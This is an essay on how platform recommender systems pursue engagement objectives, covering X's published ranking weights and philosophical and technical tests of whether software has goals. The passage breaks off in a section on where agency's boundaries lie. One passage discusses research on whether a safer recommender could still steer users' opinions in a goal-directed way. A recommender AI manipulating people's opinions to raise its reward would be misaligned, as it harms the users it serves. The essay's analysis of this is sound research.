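# Platforms with Their Own Goals: Whether Algorithmic Platforms Are Agents, and Who Answers for Them

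## What a platform's objective is and how its recommender system pursues it

When a person opens a video app and lets it run, software makes most of the choices. She decides when to start and stop, and she may skip a video that bores her. The software chooses what comes next from a stock that can reach billions of items, and it chooses differently for her than for her neighbour. Social media feeds, music services, news apps and online shops work in much the same way.

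Services like these are platforms, which are online services that connect groups of people (here viewers, video makers and advertisers) and set how they find and deal with one another. The software that selects and orders what each user sees is the platform's recommender system. People build or train it to increase some measurable quantity, such as minutes watched or purchases, and that quantity is its objective. Viewers do not choose the objective and usually could not name it.

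Software that pushes a number up day after day looks from the outside somewhat as if it has an aim, and people readily say that an app "wants" them to keep watching. It is an open question whether this is more than a figure of speech, and what exactly would be doing the wanting. These questions matter in practice because they bear on accountability, the obligation to explain one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A company can be accountable, but it is much less clear who is accountable when a ranking formula has effects that nobody chose.

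Most recommender systems are built around engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by academics and by practitioners from companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, defines engagement as behaviours that somebody thinks correlate with value to the user, the platform or others. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of something that matters but is hard to measure. Behavioural proxies are plentiful and easy to collect, but their accuracy varies between users. If older users read more slowly than younger ones, time spent on a page will overstate how satisfied the older users are. A proxy can also become less accurate once people act on it, as exam results do when teachers start teaching to the test. This effect is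 usually called Goodhart's law.

### From a stock of videos to a feed

Stray and colleagues describe a simplified design that many commercial systems share, and X (formerly Twitter) has published enough of its code to fill in the details for one real feed.

Before ranking, moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Next, in candidate generation, fast, rough algorithms cut the remaining items down to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user at that moment. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) describes two sources of candidates for its "For You" feed. The first is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is a search of the whole network that represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

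A model that uses more computation then estimates how likely this user is to respond to each candidate in each of several ways. X's model, Phoenix, is a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) that takes in the user's recent history of likes, replies and so on. The May notes list fifteen responses that it predicts, including welcome ones, such as a like, reply, repost or follow, and signs of annoyance ("not interested", mute, block, report). X designed the model so that a post gets the same estimates whatever other candidates are in the batch.

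The platform combines the estimates for each item into a single score and sorts the items by it. Many systems then adjust the list to avoid, for example, five videos in a row on one subject. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of X's code, X gathers a few thousand posts for each request, keeps 50 after scoring and displays 35. It keeps the extra 15 because some posts will fail a final check on whether the user may see them.

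The platform then logs what the user does. Her latest responses join the history that the model uses at her next request, so her feed can change within an evening even though the model itself stays the same. More slowly, engineers use the logged responses of many users to train the next version of the model. The logs cover only videos that the feed displayed, so they don't include how she would have responded to the thousands of others.

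### The score, with two videos

The middle of this process fits on one line. For a user u and an item i,

score(u, i) = w₁ × p₁(u, i) + w₂ × p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ × pₙ(u, i)

Each p is a prediction about one response, such as the probability of a like, the probability of a report, or the expected number of minutes watched. These predictions vary by user and item. Each w is a weight, a fixed number that someone at the company enters to set how much that response counts.

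Suppose a recommender system is choosing between two videos to show a viewer next. Video A is a clear lesson on a guitar piece she has been meaning to learn, and if asked the next day, she would say she was glad she had watched it. Video B is a string of strangers' quarrels filmed in car parks. She would watch it for longer, but she would not say she was glad she had. The numbers that follow are invented.

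| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted minutes watched | 4 | 9 |
| Predicted probability that she would call it worth her time | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Score with weights 1 (minutes) and 2 (worth her time) | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| Score with weights 1 (minutes) and 12 (worth her time) | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Video B wins easily with the lower weight on the viewer's own verdict, and video A wins with the higher weight. The order changes when that weight passes 10, because B's lead of 5 minutes then equals A's lead of 0.5 in probability multiplied by 10. Only the weight differs between the two rows of scores; the viewer, the videos and the model's predictions about them are the same. If the formula counted only minutes, whether she would be glad to have watched each video could not affect the result.

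What holds people's attention can differ from what they approve of. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) cites survey research in which many people reported watching more television than they endorsed afterwards. The second row of the table also reflects real practice. YouTube asks samples of its users to evaluate earlier recommendations, and Facebook has asked whether particular posts were worth people's time. Few users ever see such a question, so companies commonly train a model to predict, from behaviour, how any given user would have answered. The prediction can then go into the score like any other, but it is still a proxy, a guess at an answer to a questionnaire, and needs checking against real answers.

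The 2022 synthesis cites a 2019 paper on YouTube by Zhao and colleagues among its sources for both scores of this type and YouTube's satisfaction surveys. The 2021 paper cites it as an example of engineers adding a further aim during training. So by 2019 at the latest, YouTube's published account of its ranking included more than one quantity, and the company had to decide how much each should count.

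### What X has published

X is the large platform whose ranking weights outsiders can discuss with some confidence, because the company, then called Twitter, released ranking code in March 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites an interpretation by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. By his reading, a like counted as much as half a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original poster answered as much as 75 retweets.

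X released the code for a rebuilt system in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Elon Musk promised to do the same every four weeks, with notes for developers. The notes to the May release set out the weighted sum, with positive weights for likes and reposts and negative weights for blocks and reports, but don't give the values. X published the values on 13 August 2026, and the table gives the main ones as copied in Foreground Digital's (2026) *X published the real rules of reach*. Foreground is a marketing agency and not an ideal source, but its figures match the multiples in VietTimes' *X hé lộ bí mật thuật toán* wherever the two overlap.

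| Predicted response | Weight, August 2026 | Relative to a like |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 | 40 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
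| Report | −234 | −468 |

(Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives the follow weight as 8, apparently taking the multiple for the weight.)

The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of the likes or reports a post has already received, so people were wrong to conclude from the last row that one report cancels 468 likes. For example, if the model predicts a 5 percent chance that a viewer will like a post, that adds 0.025 to the score. A 1 in 10,000 chance that she will report it subtracts 0.023, which nearly cancels the gain from the like. A 1 percent chance that she will reply adds 0.05.

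The weights in the table also reflect how often people take an action, not only how much X values it, according to a comment in the code that both *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Foreground Digital describe. Hardly anyone copies a link, for example, so the predicted probabilities are tiny and need a large multiplier to make any difference. A weight of 20 is therefore partly a judgement of value and partly a correction for rarity, and the published number does not separate the two. A reply was worth 27 reposts in 2023 and 5 in August 2026, but the underlying model had changed too, so the drop does not by itself show that X came to value arguments less.

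*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that the platform makes after calculating the sum. Each is a decision about what people see that the formula does not include. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score, and a third keeps 43.75 percent. Posts from accounts that the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. One little-seen post by a small account can be raised to around fifteenth place. After ranking, a separate component may move posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

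X gave outside researchers early access, and they trained and ran the Phoenix scorer on their own, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This shows that the published code works, but not that X runs the same code every day, as Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, claims. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X deliberately left out the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it fears that spammers would use them.

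The numbers also go out of date quickly. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another outsider who reads each release with an AI model's help, found the "not interested" penalty at −47.52 in late September, −52.27 in mid October and −55.72 around the start of December. The value of a like had risen to 0.708 by then, so the penalty had shrunk from about 86 likes to about 79. He also found that X had begun to label posts that fish for replies, with a note that predicted replies to such posts no longer count in the ranking. He could not confirm that the change was live, because one switch is missing from the public code, but if it is, X has fixed its own proxy after people learned to game it.

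### Predicting the next response, or planning for many

In the ranking described so far, the model estimates how the viewer will respond to the next screenful, and the platform sorts by those estimates. Stray and colleagues call recommenders that look no further ahead "myopic", and in 2022 they reported that most deployed systems were of this kind. A myopic system may still use a long history. They mention a YouTube model, described by its builders in 2018, that summarised a user's past behaviour in a running internal state, and Phoenix also reads a history of engagement. But these models use the past to better predict the next response, and no part of the score covers responses after that.

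Reinforcement learning can look ahead. It is a way of training by trial and reward: the system acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself so that it more often does what led to high totals. The total is usually a sum in which later rewards count for somewhat less,

total = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the first session, r₂ from the second, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the first session matters, and the system is myopic again. With γ near 1, a session next month counts for almost as much as tonight's. If the reward is watch time, training favours whatever way of choosing videos brings the most watch time over the whole run of sessions, including choices that cost a few minutes today and earn them back later.

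The two kinds of system can choose different videos for the same viewer. In the invented example, she watches video A, a guitar lesson, for 4 minutes and video B, a quarrel, for 9. If the platform plays her one video each time she opens the app, a predictor that sorts by minutes always picks B. Suppose that quarrels leave her slightly ashamed, so that she opens the app on two evenings a week, whereas with guitar lessons she opens it on five. B then brings 18 minutes a week and A brings 20, so a system that planned for total watch time (with γ close to 1) would switch her to the lessons. If the quarrels instead become a habit and bring her back on six evenings, B brings 54 minutes, and the planner's margin for B is even larger than the predictor's. A longer horizon changes how the system pursues watch time, but whether the viewer benefits depends on her habits, because the reward still doesn't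 include her own opinion of the videos.

As of 2022, platforms that used reinforcement learning mostly used it to raise long-term engagement. Stray and colleagues think it could be put to better use with a better reward, such as planning a graded course of lessons for a student. They also list reasons why reinforcement learning is hard to use, whatever the reward. Engineers usually train these systems on old logs, which record how people responded to a different recommender. There can be millions of possible actions. People may also take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in their recommendations, which delays the reward.

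X's published ranking is one of the predictors, since it estimates responses to each post and adds them up. But a platform with a myopic model can still have a long-run direction, which comes from the testing procedure and the people who run it. Companies test a new version of the software on a small group of users, compare the group with everyone else on a few headline measures, and keep the version if the measures look good. If one of the measures is how many people are still using the service weeks later, the company selects for retention with each new version, even though no single model's calculations extend past the next screen.

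### Four things people call the platform's goal

"The platform's goal" can now mean several different things, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

The company's owners and executives set its commercial aim, which for most large platforms is profit. But Stray and colleagues note that in many businesses, better content selection does not directly increase revenue. A subscription service depends on subscribers renewing, while an advertising-funded service often picks its ads with a separate recommender that has its own objective. Some operators do not aim to make money. Sweden's public broadcaster, for example, has its editors rate every story for importance, public service value and lifespan so that the ratings can be used in ranking.

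Managers then choose a metric that a team can track and be judged by. Product teams usually make this choice, and they often have to bargain with other teams, because a change that raises one team's metric may lower another's. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook's managers adopted "meaningful social interactions" as an explicit stand-in for well-being. The weights in a score are also part of this choice, because they determine how much of one outcome the company will trade for another. Sometimes more senior people decide. Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* that Musk himself announced two changes to X's ranking in October 2026.

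Engineers set the training objective, the quantity that the learning procedure improves. They train a predictor like Phoenix to estimate responses accurately, so a version that correctly predicts that she will switch video B off does as well in training as one that correctly predicts that she will stay. Because this training doesn't reward the model for keeping her there, the common picture of an algorithm that "learns to addict you" is often wrong in detail. The push toward more watching comes afterwards, when the platform multiplies the predictions by positive weights and puts the highest scores on top. With reinforcement learning, the training itself increases watch time. Two feeds could look the same to a viewer and still differ in this way, which matters for [any argument about whether the software itself has a goal](#).

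Last, there is the tendency of the running system, which is what the feed brings about once millions of people are posting and responding to it. No one sets this tendency, which results from the weights and the model, the habits of viewers, and the efforts of those who want their attention. The standard example is early recommenders that ranked by clicks. Their designers wanted relevant items, but the feeds filled up with sensational headlines over thin articles. Several companies responded by counting the time people spent on a page after clicking. Stray and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that such a repair can create a new tendency that is harder to measure, since optimizing for time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

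In a recent case, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in August 2026 to a study of angry content on the platform. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response, and that X had been aware of it. By his account, X had put a high weight on replies and the model had correctly predicted that furious people reply, so posts that infuriated people ranked higher, though nobody had asked for an angrier feed. X's remedy was to give a predicted reply more weight when the post comes from a friend. Bier called this a fifteenfold boost, but according to the reading of the code in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two users follow each other, making the weight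 four times as large. Bier also said that ragebait had since fallen by an order of magnitude, while Engadget's reporter saw no such improvement in her own feed. The new weight is public, but only measuring the feeds people actually get could settle whether ragebait has fallen that much.

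## When a system can be said to have a goal

For a time, X's feed reliably spread posts that made people angry, though nobody at the company had asked for that. Whether making people angry was one of the platform's goals depends on what counts as having a goal. Engineers and philosophers have proposed several tests, and the same software can pass some and fail others.

It helps to keep one example fixed. Suppose that each time a video ends, an app has four more ready for the viewer. A model predicts how many minutes she would watch each one, and the software plays the video with the highest prediction. The predictions are good but imperfect: the software plays the video that she would really have watched longest 85 percent of the time, and each of the other three 5 percent of the time. The model stays the same all week, and on Sunday night an automatic process retrains it on the week's logs.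 (The app and its numbers are fictional.)

### Behaviour aimed at an outcome

The oldest of these tests, from Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), defines purpose without referring to minds. It is based only on an object's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, not on what is inside the object. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this test, while a roulette wheel is built specifically to have no purpose. A clock also fails the test because its hands are not moving toward any final position, even though it runs in an orderly way and its maker had a purpose.

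On their account, purposeful behaviour also needs negative feedback at some point, meaning that signals from the goal correct the object when it strays. A torpedo, for example, steers by the difference between its heading and the direction of the ship. Some pursuers also predict, as a cat does when it runs to where the mouse is about to be. An amoeba only moves toward where a source is now.

The video app fits this definition awkwardly. It always ranks more minutes above fewer, so it has no final condition to reach and no gap to close. The Sunday retraining most resembles the torpedo, because it compares predicted minutes with actual minutes and adjusts the model to shrink the error. On a strict reading, then, the system's purpose is accurate prediction, which is not what people mean when they complain that an app wants them to keep watching. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their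 definition was vague, even "operationally largely meaningless", but they thought the concept of purpose was too useful to give up.

A looser criterion, common in artificial intelligence, allows a goal to be a quantity with no upper limit. By this criterion, a system pursues an outcome if its choices bring that outcome about more often than random choices would. Random choices would pick the longest-watched of four videos 25 percent of the time. The app picks it 85 percent of the time, so it easily meets the criterion. But if she would watch all four videos for the same length of time, no way of choosing could do better than chance, and the same software would have no goal in that setting.

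This criterion is too broad, though, because the app beats chance at many things. Videos that she watches for longer also drain more of her phone's battery and delay her bedtime. If beating chance were enough, draining her battery and keeping her up late would be goals of the app, just as increasing her viewing time would be.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) to running large organisations, accepted something close to this in his well-known slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. According to *POSIWID* (Manning, 2020), Beer told an audience at the University of Valladolid in 2002 that the slogan stands for a "bald fact", and that this is a better starting point than good intentions or moral judgements. *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or* (Jose, 2022) quotes his remark that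 a good observer will impute a system's purpose from its actions and the resulting state, a wording that makes purpose something an observer assigns after looking.

Not every regular effect of a system is a purpose, though the slogan, taken literally, implies that it is. City buses predictably produce exhaust fumes and hospitals predictably give some of their patients infections, but nobody would say that a bus company exists to make fumes. The app's effect on batteries is likewise regular without being a purpose.

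Beer's slogan works better as advice about evidence. If a company says its feed brings friends together, but the feed has mostly produced arguments for years and managers have knowingly kept the formula, the company's description is a poor guide to what the feed will do next year. That is a fair reason to distrust mission statements. But the slogan gives no way to distinguish an effect the company would remove at the first opportunity from one it would make an effort to keep. X's managers say they reduced ragebait once they had traced it to the reply predictor. By the slogan, spreading anger was a purpose of the feed until it stopped, regardless of the managers' attitude to it.

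One way to tell a goal from a side effect is to ask what the system would do if the effect no longer occurred. If the viewer bought a phone whose battery never ran down, the app would go on playing her the same videos. If she lost interest in strangers' quarrels and stopped watching those videos, it would soon play her something else. Watch time helps explain the app's choices in a way that battery use does not. The remaining tests are different attempts to specify what kind of explanation this is.

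### Predicting a system by its beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has goals if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it has them. Under this approach, which he called the intentional stance, an observer treats the system as having beliefs and desires, works out what it would be rational for it to do, and expects it to do that. An observer of the app would reason that it wants viewing time and believes she will watch a quarrel for nine minutes and a guitar lesson for four, so it will play the quarrel. The observer can make this prediction without knowing anything about neural networks, and will usually be right. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* quotes Dennett's conclusion that anything we can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

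This improves on Beer's slogan because treating a side effect as a system's goal usually leads to bad predictions. Suppose one of the four videos is short but has a very high resolution, so it drains more battery than the others. Someone who assumes the app's goal is to drain her battery will expect it to play that video, and will usually be wrong.

The standard objection is that the stance counts far too many things as having goals. We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, and the prediction is right every time. If successful prediction is enough, a thermostat has beliefs and desires, and critics conclude that the words have lost their meaning.

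Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as a very minor case of a system with a goal. The usual defence is that the stance is justified to the extent that it helps us predict what a system will do. Anyone who knows that a thermostat contains a metal strip that bends in the cold can predict its behaviour just as well without mentioning wants. With a chess program or a person, no simpler method of prediction is available in practice. The app is somewhere between them. Its last step, playing the video with the highest number, is as simple as a thermostat, but the numbers come from a network with too many parts for anyone to follow by hand, so assuming that the app seeks more minutes of viewing substantially simplifies prediction.

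If treating a system as having a goal helps us predict its behavior, that might be all it takes for the system to have one, as Dennett thought, or it might only be a sign that the system probably has one. A rock that blocks a pipe behaves as if it wanted to stop the water, even though it only happens to fit.

### What if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper written mostly by researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that takes the system from what it observes to what it does. A rock that blocks a pipe may be exactly the right size to stop the flow, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit is an agent, because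 if customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, it would charge a different price.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten, and ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction one time in four. The mouse heads right. If an experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, it heads left. The mouse also heads left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so bad that it usually slips the wrong way, because setting off to the left is then the best way to end up on the right.

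A further experiment separates ends from means. If the experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. If a system keeps adapting to changes in some outcome even after that outcome no longer leads to anything else, the outcome is one of its goals and not just a means to one.

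A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold and make the room colder. But if the designers had known about such a heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Likewise, they generally don't count a frozen reinforcement learning policy as an agent, but they do count the training process as one.

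The same point applies to the video app. Suppose that on Monday the company starts to insert a loud advertisement one minute into every quarrel, and viewers who used to stay for nine minutes now leave after one. Playing a quarrel now has a different effect. If the model works only from fixed facts about the viewer, such as her age and language, the app goes on playing quarrels all week, much as the thermostat goes on cooling the room. On Sunday night the company retrains the model on logs that include the short visits, and from then on the app plays guitar lessons. By this test, the model is an agent only together with its weekly retraining, and the goal of that combined system is minutes watched.

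X's model, which reads each user's recent history, is a less clear case. When a viewer starts to abandon videos of quarrels, a model of this type may predict fewer minutes for the next one that same evening. This looks like adaptation to someone who only watches the feed, but if the history is treated as one more input, the policy has not changed, since the same history still leads to the same video. The model can probably adapt this way only to changes that resemble something in its training data. Many past viewers got bored with a type of video, so the model has learned what usually follows. If a change has no precedent in the logs, the model can't adapt to it until it is retrained.

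We can also widen the boundary to include the company. Suppose minutes stopped bringing in advertising money. The retraining process would keep raising minutes, but the managers would soon choose another objective. So minutes are the software's goal but only a means to revenue for the company. Kenton and colleagues warn that the test depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out the real goal but includes its direct cause, the method labels the cause as the goal. An analyst who left out revenue would therefore conclude that the company's goal is to maximise minutes.

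Kenton and colleagues also applied the causal test to a proposal for safer recommenders. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for her actual clicks, so that shifting her opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton's group, which included Everitt, concluded that whether this works depends on where the user model comes from. Engineers usually build such models from past users' clicks, which already reflect how people respond to what they see. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the predicted clicks would differ, and so would the recommender's choices. By the causal test, the system would therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although the proposal's diagram seemed to rule this out.

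### How much a goal helps to predict

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, which can change with how the analyst draws the model. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on the causal test, point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that it requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", the rules by which other variables behave. If the same mouse and cheese are described without those labels, the test finds no agent. They used Dennett's idea to build a numerical measure of how much assuming that a system is pursuing a given outcome helps to predict its behaviour.

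The calculation compares two ways of guessing what the system will do. One is to guess at random, giving each option the same probability. The other is to assume a goal, but without assuming that the system is any good at reaching it. For each possible level of success, the method uses the most random pattern of choices that would achieve that level, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single choice among several videos, this gives

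P(video) = exp(β × value of that video) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the videos

where "value" is how well a video serves the supposed goal and β is a number for how strongly the choices depend on it. With β at 0 every video is equally likely. As β rises, the best video becomes close to certain. The analyst picks the β that best fits what the system really does, and then calculates

goal-directedness = average of ln P(video chosen) − ln(1 / number of videos)

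The result is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

The app's supposed goal is to play the longest-watched of the four videos, so that video has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. The app plays it 85 percent of the time, so the best β is ln 17, or about 2.83, which gives that video a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. The average log probability of what the app plays is then 0.85 × ln 0.85 + 0.15 × ln 0.05, or −0.59. Random guessing gives ln(1/4), or −1.39. The difference is 0.80 nats, out of a possible 1.39.

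| How often the app plays the longest-watched video (other plays split evenly) | Goal-directedness in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 |
| 85% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 |
| 0% | 0.29 |

An app that finds the right video half the time does twice as well as chance but gets only about a tenth of the possible score. In the last row, an app that never plays the longest-watched video scores higher than one that often does, because chance would rarely produce such steady avoidance either. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative in such cases if the difference between seeking and avoiding matters.

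The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. If the goal is only to play something that she will watch for at least a minute, and three of the four videos would do, an app that succeeds every time scores only 0.29, because random choices would usually succeed too. The paper reports the same effect for software that made the best possible moves in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. Enlarging the target from one square to four lowered the software's score for reaching it from 37.8 to 18.9.

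The measure can give a system a positive score for a goal merely because that goal overlaps with another, a weakness that matters a good deal for platforms. Suppose that on half of all occasions, the video she would watch longest is also the one she would be gladdest to have watched. Then 45 percent of the time (half of 85 plus half of 5), the app plays the video she would be gladdest to have watched, which gives it a score of 0.09 for the goal of making her glad. Nothing in the app refers to gladness, and the score comes entirely from the overlap with minutes. A company could still publish this score as evidence that its feed pursues its users' well-being. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only the conditions in which someone observes the system, and suggest that changing the conditions, as in the causal test, might distinguish a true goal from a coincidental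 one. In the example, one could use only sets of videos in which the one she would watch longest is not the one she would be gladdest to have watched, and see which the app plays.

The analyst also has to choose a sensible outcome. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the outcome should be a later effect of its behavior, such as her minutes or her opinions. Sometimes the analyst suspects a goal but has no definite hypothesis about what it is. The paper's example is a recommender that might be changing people's preferences in some unknown direction. For such cases, a version of the measure searches through many possible goals and reports the highest score. A low score may mean only that the analyst measured the wrong thing.

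Finally, the calculation needs information that outsiders rarely have. To get the 0.80, we had to assume we knew how long the viewer would have watched the three videos that the app didn't play, which a platform's logs don't record. The platform could find out by playing random videos to some of its users, but an outside researcher could not. MacDermott and colleagues say that the method needs this kind of access and that the computation may be too heavy for large systems. They tested it only on the small grid.

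### Accounts that ask for more

Many philosophers think none of this settles whether a system can act. On the standard theory of action, as Popa summarises it, someone acts only if the right sort of inner state causes her behaviour in the right way. For example, a woman's desire for coffee and her belief that there is some in the cupboard together cause her to open it. On a common reading, both states have to represent something, so a thing without mental representations cannot act.

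The app loosely fits this structure. Its prediction that she will watch a quarrel for nine minutes functions like a belief, and its rule of playing the video with the highest number functions like a desire. Philosophers disagree about whether a number in a network represents anything the way a belief does, but the comparison with desire seems weaker to me.

 It is a fixed instruction, and the software cannot weigh minutes against anything that its engineers left out.

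Stricter accounts also require reflection. The viewer can notice how many quarrels she watches, wish that she watched fewer, and delete the app. She has higher-order goals, which are aims that she adopts on reflection and uses to judge her momentary choices. Retraining improves the app's predictions of minutes but includes no step for judging whether minutes are worth pursuing. At a real platform, the product team considers that question, as several companies did when they saw what ranking by clicks had done to their feeds.

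Other philosophers hold that having goals requires consciousness. Sorting four videos by a number doesn't suggest that the software is conscious, so on their view an app "wants" things only figuratively. They can compare the app to a butterfly whose colours seem meant to fool predators, though natural selection explains the colours without any aim.

These accounts preserve the ordinary meaning of words like "intend", but Popa notes that if action requires mental representation, animals may not be agents either. The accounts also put a recommender in the same category as a hammer, although a recommender, unlike a hammer, adjusts to its circumstances.

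Popa herself takes a middle position. She adopts a definition of minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if it is distinct from its environment, does something there by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. A machine can meet these conditions without having a mind, but Popa holds that its goal belongs to the people who designed and approved it. An animal's goals, such as survival and reproduction, have a biological explanation, while only people can explain why a machine has its goals. The machine may set sub-goals, but these serve an aim that somebody gave it.

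Her main example is software that monitors a person's mental health and, when the signs are ambiguous, overestimates the risk of self-harm. This makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, so the workings of the software alone do not explain it. Similarly, an engineer could trace every step by which the video app came to play a quarrel and still not know why minutes count, because people at the company decided that they should.

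The origin of a goal may not settle whose goal it is. Employers give people many of their aims, and we still say that the employees have those aims. The natural reply is that an employee can come to reject an aim, whereas the app cannot reject minutes as its goal. That is a good reply, but it relies on whether the system can revise the goal rather than on where the goal came from, which is close to requiring reflection.

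Popa's argument also fits the weights in a formula better than it fits the effects of a running feed. Somebody at X chose to reward replies, and that goal is plainly human, but nobody chose to make the feed angry. On her account, the angry feed would be a design failure, in which software that served one human goal undermined other norms it should have respected. This description seems reasonable and avoids crediting the feed with a goal of its own, but it does not help anyone predict what the feed will do next.

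### Why the tests disagree about one app

| Test | The model during the week | The model with weekly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback toward a final condition | No clear target | Yes, but the target is accurate prediction |
| Better than random | Yes, for minutes and for many side effects | The same |
| Beer's slogan, taken literally | Every regular effect is a purpose | The same |
| Intentional stance | Yes, as far as it helps to predict | Yes, and it still helps after conditions change |
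| Causal test | No, or arguably in part if the model reads recent history | Yes, for minutes |
| Goal-directedness measure | 0.80 of 1.39 nats | Similar, and able to recover after a change |
| Popa's minimal agency | Depends on how much the model does by itself; the goal is human | Yes, but the goal is human |
| Intention, reflection or consciousness | No, on most versions | No, on most versions |

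Some of the disagreement over whether "the algorithm" has a goal is only about where the system's boundaries lie. The two columns describe different systems, so someone who says it has a goal and someone who denies it may both be right, if the first is thinking of the system over a year of retraining and the second is thinking of a single evening.

The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Whether a system beats chance depends on what it does in the conditions it meets, while the causal test depends on what it would do in other conditions. Popa considers where the goal came from, and the demanding accounts require something inside the system. In human adults these usually go together. Someone who reliably catches the early train would normally set out at a different time if the timetable changed, intends to catch it, and could decide to stop bothering. We can say she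 has a goal without deciding which of these facts makes it true. A recommender system has some of these features and lacks others, so we have to decide which ones a goal requires.

Whether to say that a platform has a goal depends on what we want to know. Saying that a video app wants the viewer to keep watching does little harm if we are only predicting which videos it will show tomorrow. To work out who should answer for those videos, we also need to know who chose minutes watched as the objective and who could replace it.

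## Which thing would be the agent: the software, the software with its users, or the company

In January, the managers of a social network tell their engineers to reduce outrage. The engineers add a penalty to the ranking formula for posts that look hostile, and within a week insults have almost vanished from the top of people's feeds. In June the company surveys its users, who say that their feeds make them as angry as they did in December. (The network is fictional, though Facebook's history comes close in places.)

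Some users will conclude that the platform wants them angry. By "the platform" they could mean the recommender system, that system together with its millions of users, or the company. The three have different boundaries and sources of goals, and each suggests a different explanation of why the outrage came back.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by Abel, Barreto and colleagues, argues that whether something is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. The boundary around a person using a stick, for example, can include the stick or leave it out. The paper makes the same point about three other conditions often set for agency: that the system is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts. In each case an observer first has to decide what counts, and Abel and colleagues think this decision is arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary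 Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

The objection seems weak about boundaries. Choosing a boundary fixes which question we are asking, and the answer can still be a matter of fact. For example, a recommender system may be unable to stop seeking replies, while the company that runs it could stop tomorrow. The objection is stronger if what counts as a goal is also arbitrary, because two people could then agree on the boundary and on every observation and still disagree without either being wrong. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose, but they mention one possible rule, preferring whichever description predicts best.

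### The recommender system alone

The narrowest candidate is the software that retrieves posts, predicts responses and sorts the results. Engineers set its goal when they write the formula, and only they can change that goal, because new data changes the predictions but not the formula's weights. This candidate can include the automatic retraining or leave it out, as with the video app.

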